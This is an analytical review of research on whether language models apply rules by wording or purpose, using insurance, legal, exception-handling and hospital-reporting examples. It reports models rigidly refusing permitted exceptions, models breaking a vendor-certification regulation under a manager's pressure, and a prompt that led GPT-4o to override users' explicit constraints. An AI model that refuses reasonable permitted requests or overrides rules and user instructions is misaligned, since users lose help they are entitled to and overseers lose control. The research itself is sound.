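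The four rules in the first two experiments on models all have innocent purposes. A model that objects to the parrot might be responding to the purpose of the restaurant's rule, or just to Paula being a nuisance. The difference matters to an insurer because its criteria may exist partly to save money, and a model that responds only to morally attractive purposes could give that one less weight than the insurer expects.

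### Time pressure and reasoning effort

People read rules more literally when they have time to think. Flanagan and colleagues made some participants answer within four seconds and others wait fifteen. Breaking a rule's wording raised the share who saw a violation by 48 percentage points among those in a hurry and by 66 points among those who waited. Going against the rule's purpose raised it by 39 points among those in a hurry and by 24 points among those who waited. The researchers' explanation is that a pause lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction.

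In their third and fourth experiments, Nunes and colleagues told models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen. The models produced a one-number answer in both conditions, so the instruction didn't change how much computation went into it. The instruction had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. When told to reflect, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, like people, became more likely to see a violation where an act broke only the wording of a rule. Of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight when told to reflect. Many of these effects disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt or the answer scale. A remark about timing can evidently affect how literally a model reads, but the effect would be hard to predict.

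The fifth experiment varied the reasoning effort of five models. Effort made no clear difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 5, the estimated effect of the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high. GPT-OSS 120B was more likely to report a violation at low effort than at medium or high, and the size of the difference varied with the kind of story.

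When Sonnet 5 reasoned more, it relied less on the wording, by about an eighth, but the researchers report no matching increase in the effect of the purpose. Saying that both models moved towards purpose would therefore go slightly beyond the results. The change fits Anthropic's description of Sonnet 5 as most literal at low effort, and it is the opposite of what happens when people have more time.

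Nunes and colleagues also looked at a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Most of it was about the wording, even in stories where the person had defeated only the purpose, and few of the sampled passages mentioned the purpose. The purpose affected the models' answers more consistently than it appeared in their written reasoning.

### Sensitivity to purpose and deciding by purpose

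A model can be sensitive to a rule's purpose and still decide every case by its wording. To see how, let $T$ be 1 if an act breaks the wording and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P$ be 1 if the act defeats the purpose and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a model's rating is

$$R = a + tT + pP,$$

where $a$ is the rating for an innocent act, $t$ is the effect of the wording and $p$ is the effect of the purpose. The model declares a violation when $R$ exceeds some threshold $c$. The service dog gets $a + t$ and the parrot gets $a + p$, so the wording decides both cases whenever

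$$a + p < c < a + t.$$

This can be true even when $p$ is large. Suppose the innocent rating is 1.5, the wording effect is 3, the purpose effect is 2 and the threshold is 4. The parrot's rating is 3.5, two points higher than that of diners without an animal, so an experimenter would rightly conclude that the purpose affects the model's ratings. But the parrot is still below the threshold, and the service dog, at 4.5, is above it. The model lets Paula in and keeps Louis out, as it would if the purpose had no effect on its ratings.

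Some results from the time-pressure experiment come close to this. They are the shares of cases in which each model classified the person as having broken the rule.

| Model and instruction | Act broke only the wording | Act defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, four seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, fifteen seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, four seconds | 54% | 46% |
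| Gemini 1.5 Pro, fifteen seconds | 70% | 49% |

When wording and purpose conflicted, Claude 3 Opus usually decided by the wording, while Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't consistently decide by either. "Models read literally" is therefore a fair summary only of Claude 3 Opus's decisions, although the experiments found that both models were sensitive to purpose.

Patient B stopped therapy because it was doing harm. A model may recognise that two more weeks of exercise would serve no purpose, and may even be less confident in refusing the operation as a result. But if it still answers "not met", B gets the same refusal as from a model that missed the problem.

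### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

Deciding whether someone broke a one-line rule is much simpler than deciding a legal case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case is based on the trial of a Yugoslav general whose army supported troops who committed atrocities. The question was whether a commander is guilty of aiding war crimes only if he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

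The experiment varied the defendant and the *precedent*, an earlier decision included in the file. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the court. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. It didn't strictly bind the judges, but it was legally relevant in a way that the defendant's remorse was not. Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times.

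GPT-4o differed most clearly from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Across all the cases, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no reliable effect on them. A precedent for reversal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold, but whether the defendant was sympathetic had no reliable effect. Overall, GPT-4o decided more like the 91 law students who also took part in the earlier research than like the judges.

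Posner and Saran call this behaviour "formalistic", meaning that the model follows the law and disregards everything else. The term slightly overstates how closely GPT-4o followed the law, since their figures imply that it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal. They suspect that it is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

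They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, it acknowledged his later efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them as irrelevant. Another attempt used a story by Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate over vehicles in the park. In it, five imaginary judges with different philosophies disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate one of their party. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse the war crimes conviction, but when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", a judge who lets policy and morality affect the outcome, it used policy arguments to defend the same result.

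So GPT-4o could describe a way of deciding that led to a different result, but it did not change its decision when told to decide that way. This resembles the gap between being sensitive to a rule's purpose and deciding by it, but only partly, because sympathy for a defendant is not the purpose of a law against aiding war crimes. A judge could ignore the defendant's remorse and still interpret the law according to its purpose. The study is better evidence that GPT-4o sets aside considerations outside the law than that it reads the law literally.

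The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when the model was told to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. That instruction also made GPT-4o follow the precedent more closely. Asking a model to assess a decision can evidently give different results from asking it to make one, even if the file is the same.

### Replications on newer models

Posner and Saran first used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model that could not read the longest documents in full and worked partly from its own summaries of them. They repeated the experiment on newer models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the temperature. In twelve of the fourteen reruns, the results were again closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models that read the full documents did respond to sympathy, but not consistently.

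A second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a car accident case from an experiment with 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers injuries worth $750,000 in damages. Kansas law would limit damages to $250,000, Nebraska law has no limit, and the judge has to choose which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, a looser standard that the experiment treated as pointing to the state where both parties lived.

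| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law, as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, regardless of which person the file presented more sympathetically. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but its results make it less likely that GPT-4o's formalism was peculiar to an early system.

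GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. This is surprising because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions more literally, which might be expected to help it apply a firm legal rule. Following a user's instructions literally is evidently a different skill from applying a rule found in the case file.

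Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were errors. The judges chose Kansas law, with its limit on damages, in 31% of cases, although it was the legally correct choice in 46%. They avoided the limit more often under the South Dakota standard than under the Wyoming rule. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and used the discretion the standard gave them. The standard arguably permits this, since the legal materials list several relevant connections and say only that the shared home state is "likely" to be the right one.

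If so, GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard is less impressive, because the model may have turned a flexible standard into a fixed test. This possibility matters to anyone who writes a loose criterion hoping for case-by-case judgment. It is only a possibility, though, because the precedents in the file favoured the shared home state and the model had no strong legal reason to depart from them.

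### What "Did he break the rule?" can show

The question Nunes and colleagues asked helps show which features of a case affect a model's reading of a rule, but it shows less about what the model would decide, since people often separate the two. A restaurant owner can agree that Louis broke the rule and still show him to a table. An experienced nurse might say that patient B doesn't meet the therapy criterion and that the insurer should approve the operation anyway. If the answer form offers only "met" and "not met", a model can't give the nurse's answer, and its reading of the criterion becomes the decision.

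A "no" can be misleading too. In seven experiments, Turri and Blouw (*Excuse Validation*, 2015) found that roughly half of people deny that someone broke a rule if the person broke it blamelessly. They seem to do this to avoid implying blame. A model trained on human writing might answer that Louis broke no rule for a similar reason, without having concluded that the rule doesn't cover service dogs. This leniency might not extend to patient B, because answering that an insurer's criterion is "not met" doesn't imply blame.

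Hannikainen and colleagues found that people read rules more literally in a game that rewarded them for giving the same answer as another player without communicating. The wording gives strangers something to agree on when their moral views differ. Telling a model to be consistent with other reviewers might therefore make its decisions more literal, although none of these experiments tested that on models.

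*Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results in which even the best models could give an implausible answer when they had to choose between yes and no. The questions were about legal interpretation, such as whether a certain kind of work counts as "landscaping". The best models were less affected by the phrasing of the prompt than smaller ones, and their answers correlated to some degree with people's.

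The stories also make it easier than real files do to take a rule's purpose into account. Each story states the purpose in a sentence, whereas the therapy criterion omits its purpose, which is to prevent needless surgery. The relevant fact, such as the parrot's squawking, is easy to find in a story two lines long, but the fact that Patient C attended two therapy sessions in six weeks might be somewhere in forty pages of clinic notes. To refuse C for the right reason, a model would have to find the two sessions, work out why the insurer wanted therapy, and give that reason more weight than a reading under which C qualifies. The experiments with rules mostly tested the last step.

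## Exceptions to a rule whose wording is clear

In some edge cases, the wording of the rule is clear and the only question is whether to depart from it. If a friend asks someone to buy flour for no more than $10, flour at $10.01 is too expensive, however the terms are defined. Patient B, whom therapy was harming, clearly did not complete six weeks.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) put this question to people and language models in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They start from the economics of contracts, where a complete contract would say what each party owes in every possible situation. Most contracts are incomplete because foreseeing and negotiating everything costs too much. Sometimes a party also keeps quiet on purpose, as when an athlete doesn't ask for an injury clause because asking would reveal an old injury.

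### Ten rules at six levels

Each of the ten scenarios has a rule and six versions of a request that breaks it. In some scenarios, the versions differ in how far the request breaks the rule. For example, the price of the flour ranges from $10.01 to $25. In others, they differ in the reason for breaking it. For example, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father, who is leaving for a vacation, major surgery or a hospice. The remaining rules cover shirt returns, university admissions, bank loans, an executive's phone calls, red lights, food stamps, late essays and pizza deliveries.

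In December 2024, 303 people in the United States judged all ten scenarios online. Each person saw each scenario at a randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and level. They answered yes or no and then explained why. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic answered the same questions between 5 and 1,000 times per combination.

| Request | People who granted it |
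|---|---|
| Buy flour one cent over the friend's limit | 92.3% |
| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps to a family one dollar over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

In many of the 60 combinations, the models refused nearly every time. People refused reliably less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, showed the same pattern. The models were most flexible about the red light and the shirts.

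The shirt is a less clear example than the flour. The shop accepts returns only of shirts in their "original condition", and a shirt that arrived torn is arguably still in the condition in which the customer got it. The scenario rules out this reading by stating that the customer does not have the shirt in its original condition, and o1 refused the return for that reason. People mostly talked about blame. One wrote, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible", which is a view about fairness that may or may not match what the shop wanted from its policy.

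### Strictness and severity

One shopper might pay $10.01 for the flour but not $10.25, and a less strict one might pay up to $11, but both would be more reluctant to pay $25. The models' refusals mostly didn't vary in this way. They refused flour that was a cent too expensive about as reliably as flour that was $15 too expensive. As people's willingness to accept a return rose, Anthropic's models even became less likely to refuse it and then more likely.

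Scenarios that vary only the price make it hard to distinguish a reader who ignores the size of an overrun from one who tolerates no overrun. Scenarios that vary the reason are more informative, because even a reader who normally rejects every small overrun might make an exception for a good enough reason. For example, a strict airline agent might refuse to change a ticket for a vacation but change it for a hospice visit. An agent who refuses both either hasn't weighed the reason or has decided that no reason counts.

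If a reviewer who is strict but considers severity refuses a case, that is some evidence that the violation was large or the excuse weak. Refusals that ignore severity don't provide that evidence, so a supervisor looking for doubtful decisions would find the family at $151 and the family at $400 in the same pile. Making the model more lenient across the board wouldn't help, because it would then approve more of both.

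The decline in people's refusals looks slightly smoother than it was, because DiSorbo and colleagues reordered the levels after seeing the answers so that refusals always fell from one level to the next. Their original order correlated with the final one at 0.77. The flour prices needed no reordering, but people were more willing to deliver a pizza 20 miles than 15, which is presumably noise.

### Who may waive a dollar

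DiSorbo and colleagues describe the exceptions that people granted as "necessary and appropriate", but their survey can't establish that, because it only records what 303 people said they would do when saying yes had no consequences for them. A real benefits officer, however sympathetic, may have no legal power to waive an income limit, even by one dollar. In the scenario, the family above the limit can still get benefits, but they can take up to 45 days to arrive, which is a long time to wait for food. The policy does already provide for families above the limit, though, and an officer who made an exception would be overriding that provision.

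The flour is an easier case because the friend who set the limit can also waive it, and she would almost certainly do so to get her cake. A shop can also waive its own returns policy, although the agent on the phone might need a manager's permission. None of the three scenarios says who can waive the rule, and each required a yes-or-no answer. A sensible shopper would probably call the friend. GPT-4o once refused to buy the flour and suggested telling the friend the price, but the experiment counted only the "No" at the start of its answer.

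DiSorbo and colleagues concede part of this objection. They write that inflexibility may be desirable where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people, and that professionals might follow policy more closely than laypeople. They defend flexibility in their own scenarios by arguing that the people the model deals with bear the consequences. This seems only half right, because although a borrower with a low credit score bears the consequences of a refusal, the bank bears much of the risk of an approval.

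It is uncertain whether professionals are stricter. Hannikainen's legal experts were more literal than laypeople, but the judges in the war crimes case followed precedent less than students did. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models with formal points systems and with the discretion of experienced caseworkers in allocating help to homeless people. Models that nobody had adapted to the task matched neither. So the gap between models and people remains even when the people are experienced professionals, although that study was about setting priorities, not waiving a clear rule.

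### Ethical prompts and step-by-step reasoning

DiSorbo and colleagues first tried telling four models to decide using an ethical theory based on consequences, duties or the virtues of a good person. The models mostly kept refusing. Under virtue ethics, the refusal rates of Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout differed reliably from people's in every combination the researchers could test. GPT-4o's differed in all but two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in all but eight.

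GPT-4o's explanations show that the ethical theories did little to constrain it. When it reasoned about the consequences of the one-cent overrun, it predicted that the friend might be upset at having her instructions ignored. When it reasoned from duty, it cited the duty to follow those instructions, and when it reasoned from virtue, it cited integrity. Each argument fits its theory, but the consequentialist one considers the friend's feelings about a penny and leaves out the benefit of having the birthday cake.

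Making GPT-4o-mini reason in steps before answering helped slightly. The model had to apply the policy and consider the exception at each step. The average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of combinations with a reliable difference fell from 60 to 51, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers asked each question only ten times in this test, compared with 1,000 times in the original one, and small samples make real differences harder to detect.

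### Fine-tuning on people's answers

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a small set of examples. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on the survey responses for each scenario. They trained some on only the yes-or-no answers and others on the answers plus people's explanations, which together averaged about 18 words. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate and people's.

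| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on the other nine scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on 50 explained answers per scenario helped GPT-4o far more than training on 303 bare ones. The GPT-4o results cover only four or five scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training files. The red-light file may have been rejected because it involved physical danger. Gemini was trained on all 303 answers for all ten scenarios and did slightly better without explanations. The paper's abstract calls explanations "critical for alignment", which is consistent with the results for GPT-4o but not for Gemini.

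The last row shows *transfer*, where training on one rule changed how the models handled others. For example, a model trained on the flour case might then treat late essays more as people do. To check whether the models had merely become more lenient, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six levels into every possible order. No other order matched people's answers as well as the true one, so the models had learned something about severity, at least on average.

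However, a small gap doesn't guarantee good decisions. A model that always sided with the majority would still be 7.7 points away from people on the one-cent flour and 40.4 points away on the nearby pizza delivery, and its average gap across the six requests in the earlier table would be about 20 points. GPT-4o's gap of 15.9 points is smaller than that, so it reflects some success at reproducing people's disagreements. An insurer wouldn't want this, because two patients with identical files should get the same answer, not a 60% chance of approval each. Some of the improvement may also come from extra randomness, since the models without fine-tuning mostly ran at a temperature of zero and the fine-tuned ones at the default. Randomness can't explain all of it, because at zero temperature the models trained on bare answers still refused much less than before, 54.2% of the time for GPT-4o and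 61.7% for Gemini.

Transfer also has a drawback. A model that has learned to overlook a penny may also handle late essays more sensibly, but the same training could make it more willing to waive an income limit that its user has no power to waive. DiSorbo and colleagues advise organisations to collect their own staff's decisions and reasoning for fine-tuning. For patient B, that would mean training the model on the decisions and reasoning of the nurses who handle such files, including cases where they sympathised with the patient but had to refuse.

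### The Rule-Intent Distinction prompt

Fine-tuning takes data and money that many organisations don't have. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, proposes a prompt instead, the Rule-Intent Distinction framework. It tells the model to achieve the user's underlying goal and to work through four steps before answering:

1. Separate the user's goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a "hard constraint", which safety, security, law or ethics makes inviolable, or as a "soft guideline", such as a preference or a budget.
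3. If the rule and the goal conflict, compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision by the classification and the comparison.

Khan tested it on GPT-4o with 20 invented scenarios. He chose the "human-aligned" answer to each in advance himself, whereas DiSorbo and colleagues had surveyed people. GPT-4o gave his chosen answer in 16 scenarios with an ordinary prompt, in 15 when told to think step by step, and in 19 with the new prompt.

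The improvement from 16 to 19 comes from three scenarios. If the prompt made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. One of the three involves a $1,501.50 laptop and a $1,500 budget. The prompt nearly gives the answer to that scenario, because it uses "The budget is $50" as an example of a soft guideline and a 1% overrun as an example of a cost to weigh.

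The other two are more troubling. One user asks for a program without external libraries (ready-made code from elsewhere), and the model recommends one anyway because it is more efficient. Another wants a story "strictly under 500 words" with three detailed backstories, and the model writes about 600. Khan counts both as successes, but the first user might be working on a computer where nobody can install anything, and the second might be entering a competition. GPT-4o had followed both instructions until the prompt told it to look for a deeper goal.

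By Khan's answer key, the new prompt failed only one of 20 scenarios, a request to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes. The model classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan regards this as the better answer, and he may well be right, but then his key was wrong in at least one case. He also writes that the prompt does as well as fine-tuning or better on this type of task, but he didn't compare the two on the same scenarios.

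With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 16 out of 20 on Khan's scenarios, though it refused nearly everything in the other study. In Khan's scenarios, it accepted an expense report one day late from an employee on medical leave, and it switched carriers when the required one had an outage. Several of the scenarios, such as showing a traveller a cheaper flight on another airline, hardly require breaking a rule, and others include an excellent excuse for breaking one. How rigid a model looks evidently depends a lot on which exceptions the experimenter asks for.

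The result depends mostly on the second step, which the model may not be able to take. For example, a six-week therapy requirement could be a hard constraint, because it is part of an insurance contract, or a soft guideline, because it exists partly to control spending. The wording doesn't show which. The insurer knows, and could state the answer in the criterion along with any exceptions it accepts.

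*PAVE* (2026), a later scheme written for simulated characters, considers the circumstances instead of the type of rule. A model rates from 1 to 100 how far a situation justifies breaking a rule, considering whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is proportionate and whether there are alternatives. In its examples, crossing against a red light scores 92 when escaping a nearby fire, 18 when escaping a distant and milder one, and 12 when in a hurry. Only emergencies and threats to safety should score highly, so the extra penny for flour would presumably not qualify. Patient B's case is stronger, unless another treatment is available.

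### Models from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Several tests of newer models are relevant to the same question, although none repeats the ten scenarios.

The closest study is *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which tested 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on requests for help with breaking rules. When the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason to break it, the models helped 22.7% of the time. They helped with 4.2% of requests to evade rules that deserved obedience, so the reason did make some difference. Across all the requests where breaking the rule was defensible, in more than half of their refusals the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience in that case.

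This resembles noticing a rule's purpose without deciding by it, but a user asking how to get round a landlord's rule has no authority over that rule, whereas an insurer can authorise a model to make exceptions. A model might also refuse because the method is dangerous, but the models still refused 59.6% of the defensible requests that a screening step had judged free of such danger. Grok 4, from xAI, helped most often, with 58.0% of defensible requests, but it also helped with 33.5% of indefensible ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive but no better at telling defensible requests from indefensible ones. Reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of defensible requests when it reasoned and 9.9% when it didn't.

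Newer models break clear rules under some kinds of pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing office suppliers under a regulation that required certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Most models obeyed a firmly worded rule when nothing else was at stake, but many broke it when the prompt mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced, or when a manager asked them to save money. A model that is too strict about a penny can therefore still be too lax about a legal requirement. A manager's pressure doesn't justify an exception, because it has no bearing on whether the rule's purpose applies.

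*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that adding context moved most models towards breaking moral rules. The average shift was small but varied by rule. It was close to zero for cheating and larger for breaking promises.

The refusals in the shirt scenario seem to have more to do with the stated policy than with reluctance to spend a company's money. In simulated customer complaints where agents could offer goodwill payments at their discretion, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* that models often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong.

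*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about showing a model past exceptions to teach it when to make new ones, although it covers close calls under refund and warranty policies, not violations of clear wording. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. It approved none of six after seeing three similar cases, without their decisions, in which the problems were much worse, such as no running water at all. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience by comparison. Across 65 requests, seeing cases with stronger grounds for approval instead of weaker ones lowered approvals by 13 to 41 percentage points in six Claude and GPT models from 2026.

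These models therefore respond to severity when the wording leaves room for it, but they judge it partly by comparison with whatever else is in the prompt. Marking the stronger cases as approved didn't fully offset this for DeepSeek, which approved 40.0% of requests after seeing three well-founded approvals and 51.5% after seeing no past cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models tested, showed no detectable tendency to follow past approvals. If an insurer showed such a model three approved patients whom therapy had badly injured, the model might become less likely to approve patient B.

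## Gaps in regulated decision criteria

Most of the rules in these experiments fit in one sentence, and the experimenters could choose the wording. Official criteria are longer, and several bodies may have written, amended and explained them over decades. Minnesota, for example, requires hospitals and outpatient surgical centres to report 29 kinds of adverse health event to the state, such as operations on the wrong patient and deaths from a fall. The state's hospitals have written down many of the questions that this list leaves open, and in June 2026 researchers published a test of how language models handle them.

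### How the gaps get in

Specialists often write official criteria for other specialists. One of the Minnesota events, as worded in the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Reporting Law*, is the death of a "normal, healthy patient" during or immediately after surgery. Anaesthetists routinely grade patients' fitness before an operation, so they know fairly precisely what "normal, healthy" means. A model can rely only on the wording unless someone tells it which grade counts.

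Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, found a similar assumption when they turned South Korea's criteria for paying for cancer drugs into test cases. Some cases had to lack a necessary fact, and they considered omitting whether the cancer had returned or spread. Clinical experts pointed out that this omission doesn't make a case incomplete if the treatment is palliative, because palliative treatments are for patients whose cancer has returned or spread.

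The same experts recognised some treatments that the insurer tends to pay for even though they don't strictly meet the criteria. A model given only the published criteria would refuse them. Habits like this make gaps in the criteria hard to find, because reviewers approve such treatments every day without having to notice that the text doesn't cover them.

Vague wording can also come from compromise. Minnesota's clause on medication errors excludes "reasonable differences in clinical judgment on drug selection and dose". People who can't agree on a list of acceptable doses can still agree on a phrase like that, because it leaves open who decides what is reasonable. This explanation of Minnesota's wording is a guess, but the phrase has the same effect whatever its origin.

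Minnesota has written down an unusual amount of its practice in applying its adverse health event definitions. The law, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Facility Requirements to Report, Analyze, and Correct*, lets the state's health commissioner consult experts "in further defining events", so the legislature evidently expected some gaps. A committee of the Minnesota Hospital Association (MHA) collects hospitals' questions and recommends answers. The latest version of its guidance, MHA's *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026), is a draft from February. It follows MHA's 2021 and 2025 editions, so the committee is still settling definitions in a law from 2003. The committee's answers are advisory, and each hospital makes the final decision about whether to report.

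Amendments can also create gaps. In 2013 the Minnesota legislature added a new subdivision, 7a, for deaths and serious injuries from metal objects in MRI areas. But in the 2014 text from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the duty to report covers the events "described in subdivisions 2 to 7", and the Revisor lists no amendment that changed this. The health department includes the new events among those that hospitals must report, and anyone who knows why the legislature added them would read the law the same way. A very literal reader, though, could conclude that hospitals needn't report them.

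### Six kinds of gap

The table sorts gaps into six kinds and illustrates each with the therapy criterion for back operations.

| Gap | What goes wrong | In the therapy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | A word has no settled meaning for the case | Does "physical therapy" include video sessions? |
| Unclear boundary value | A cut-off is missing or vague | How many sessions make six weeks of therapy? |
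| Missing exception | The wording covers a case its author would exempt | Therapy was harming patient B |
| Conflict between clauses | Two provisions give different answers | Another page of the policy asks for twelve weeks |
| Missing fact | The file lacks something the criterion needs, and there is no default | Patient D's record has no dates |
| Silence | No provision addresses the case | Does therapy before an earlier operation count? |

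Defining a term doesn't always make it clear enough to apply. Minnesota's law defines a "serious injury" as the loss of a body part, a loss of bodily function that lasts more than seven days or is still present at discharge, or an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. MHA still found this too vague, so its committee lists injuries that count, such as a broken hip, and injuries that usually don't, such as a broken finger. For staff injured in an assault, the same statutory definition comes with a different list, which uses a workplace-safety regulator's idea of first aid and counts any broken bone. If a visitor attacks a patient and a nurse and breaks a finger of each, the nurse has a serious injury and the patient probably doesn't, a difference that readers couldn't work out from the statute.

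The law doesn't define "immediately after" surgery either. The committee recommends 24 hours but doesn't explain why. It does explain why needles shorter than 13 mm left in a patient can be ignored: X-rays don't show them reliably, and research hasn't shown that they do any harm. The guidance extends this reasoning to other small objects through the test of whether anyone would probably have detected them by eye or on an X-ray. Without a reason for the 24-hour limit, readers have no similar way to decide whether a death after 25 hours should count.

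An author may have left out an exception on purpose, as with the insurer's list of three treatments. Hospitals must report severe pressure ulcers (bedsores) that patients acquire after admission. The law exempts some ulcers that had started to develop before arrival, but not those that no amount of care could have prevented. MHA considered exempting unpreventable ulcers and decided against it, noting that no universally accepted criteria exist for identifying them.

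The committee was more willing to depart from the literal wording on bedrails. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries associated with a "lack of restraints or bedrails", which read literally could include almost any bad fall from a bed without rails. Restraints are themselves dangerous, and a rule that broad might encourage hospitals to overuse them. The committee recommends reporting these cases only if someone had ordered a restraint and staff failed to use it or used it improperly. A sensible reader might have expected both this exception and the earlier one, and nothing in the wording suggests that the committee would make one and refuse the other.

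Even provisions within the guidance can conflict. MHA's definition of a fall includes every type, whether the patient slipped or fainted. Under the next recommendation, a fall isn't reportable if the patient collapsed because of an unexpected medical event, such as fainting with no history of it. A lawyer would probably apply the more specific provision, but the guidance doesn't include that rule.

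The conflict over consent is more serious. The statute makes an operation on the wrong body part reportable if it is "not consistent with" the patient's documented consent. Suppose someone looks at an X-ray back to front, so the consent form says "left" and the surgeon operates on a healthy left knee. The operation matches the form, so the statute's wording doesn't cover it. The committee recommends reporting it anyway. This is surely closer to the law's purpose, but it contradicts the wording that the guidance is supposed to explain. Another recommendation excludes unnecessary procedures that result from a diagnostic error if no document showed that they were unnecessary. That seems to exempt a biopsy done only because of a laboratory mix-up, which is one of the committee's own examples of a reportable event.

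The law's deadlines are also inconsistent. A hospital must report an event within 15 working days of discovering it, but must file its analysis of the causes within 60 days of the event itself. If a surgeon finds a sponge in a patient three months after the operation that left it there, the analysis is already a month late. The guidance counts the 60 days from discovery instead.

MHA uses different defaults for different events when a fact is missing. In one of its examples, a patient hits their head in a fall and dies two days later after a heart attack. There is no autopsy, and the clinical team can't rule out that the fall contributed, so the hospital should report the death. But under the guidance, an allegation of sexual assault is reportable only if there is also a staff witness, sufficient clinical evidence or an admission by the perpetrator. A model that learned from the fall example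 to report whenever in doubt would wrongly report an allegation that had none of these.

Finally, the provisions don't cover every case. Hospitals must report the irretrievable loss of an irreplaceable biological specimen, but the law doesn't specify who reports one that disappears between two buildings. The committee's answer is that the courier is responsible if it signed for the specimen and the destination has no record of receiving it, but a hospital that contracted the courier must report the loss. For injuries to newborns, the committee wrote lists of what counts and what doesn't, and it asks hospitals to send in any case that fits neither list for a group of experts to review. This is called *escalation*, which means passing a case to a person because the criteria or the facts don't settle it.

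The six categories overlap. Patient E's video sessions raise a question about an undefined term, but one could also say the policy is silent about video. The choice of category matters less than whether more facts about the case would settle the question. If they would, the model should ask for them. If the rule itself is the problem, asking will only delay the decision.

### Missing facts in cancer-drug claims

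South Korea has a single national insurer, and a government agency reviews claims for cancer drugs after hospitals have given the drugs. Seo and colleagues built 222 cases from the agency's criteria for three gynaecological cancers. For each of 74 treatments, they described one patient who met every condition, one who clearly failed a condition, and one whose file lacked a necessary fact. For example, a patient with recurrent cervical cancer qualifies for topotecan as a second-line treatment but not as a first-line treatment. If the file omits the line of treatment, nobody can tell whether the insurer should pay.

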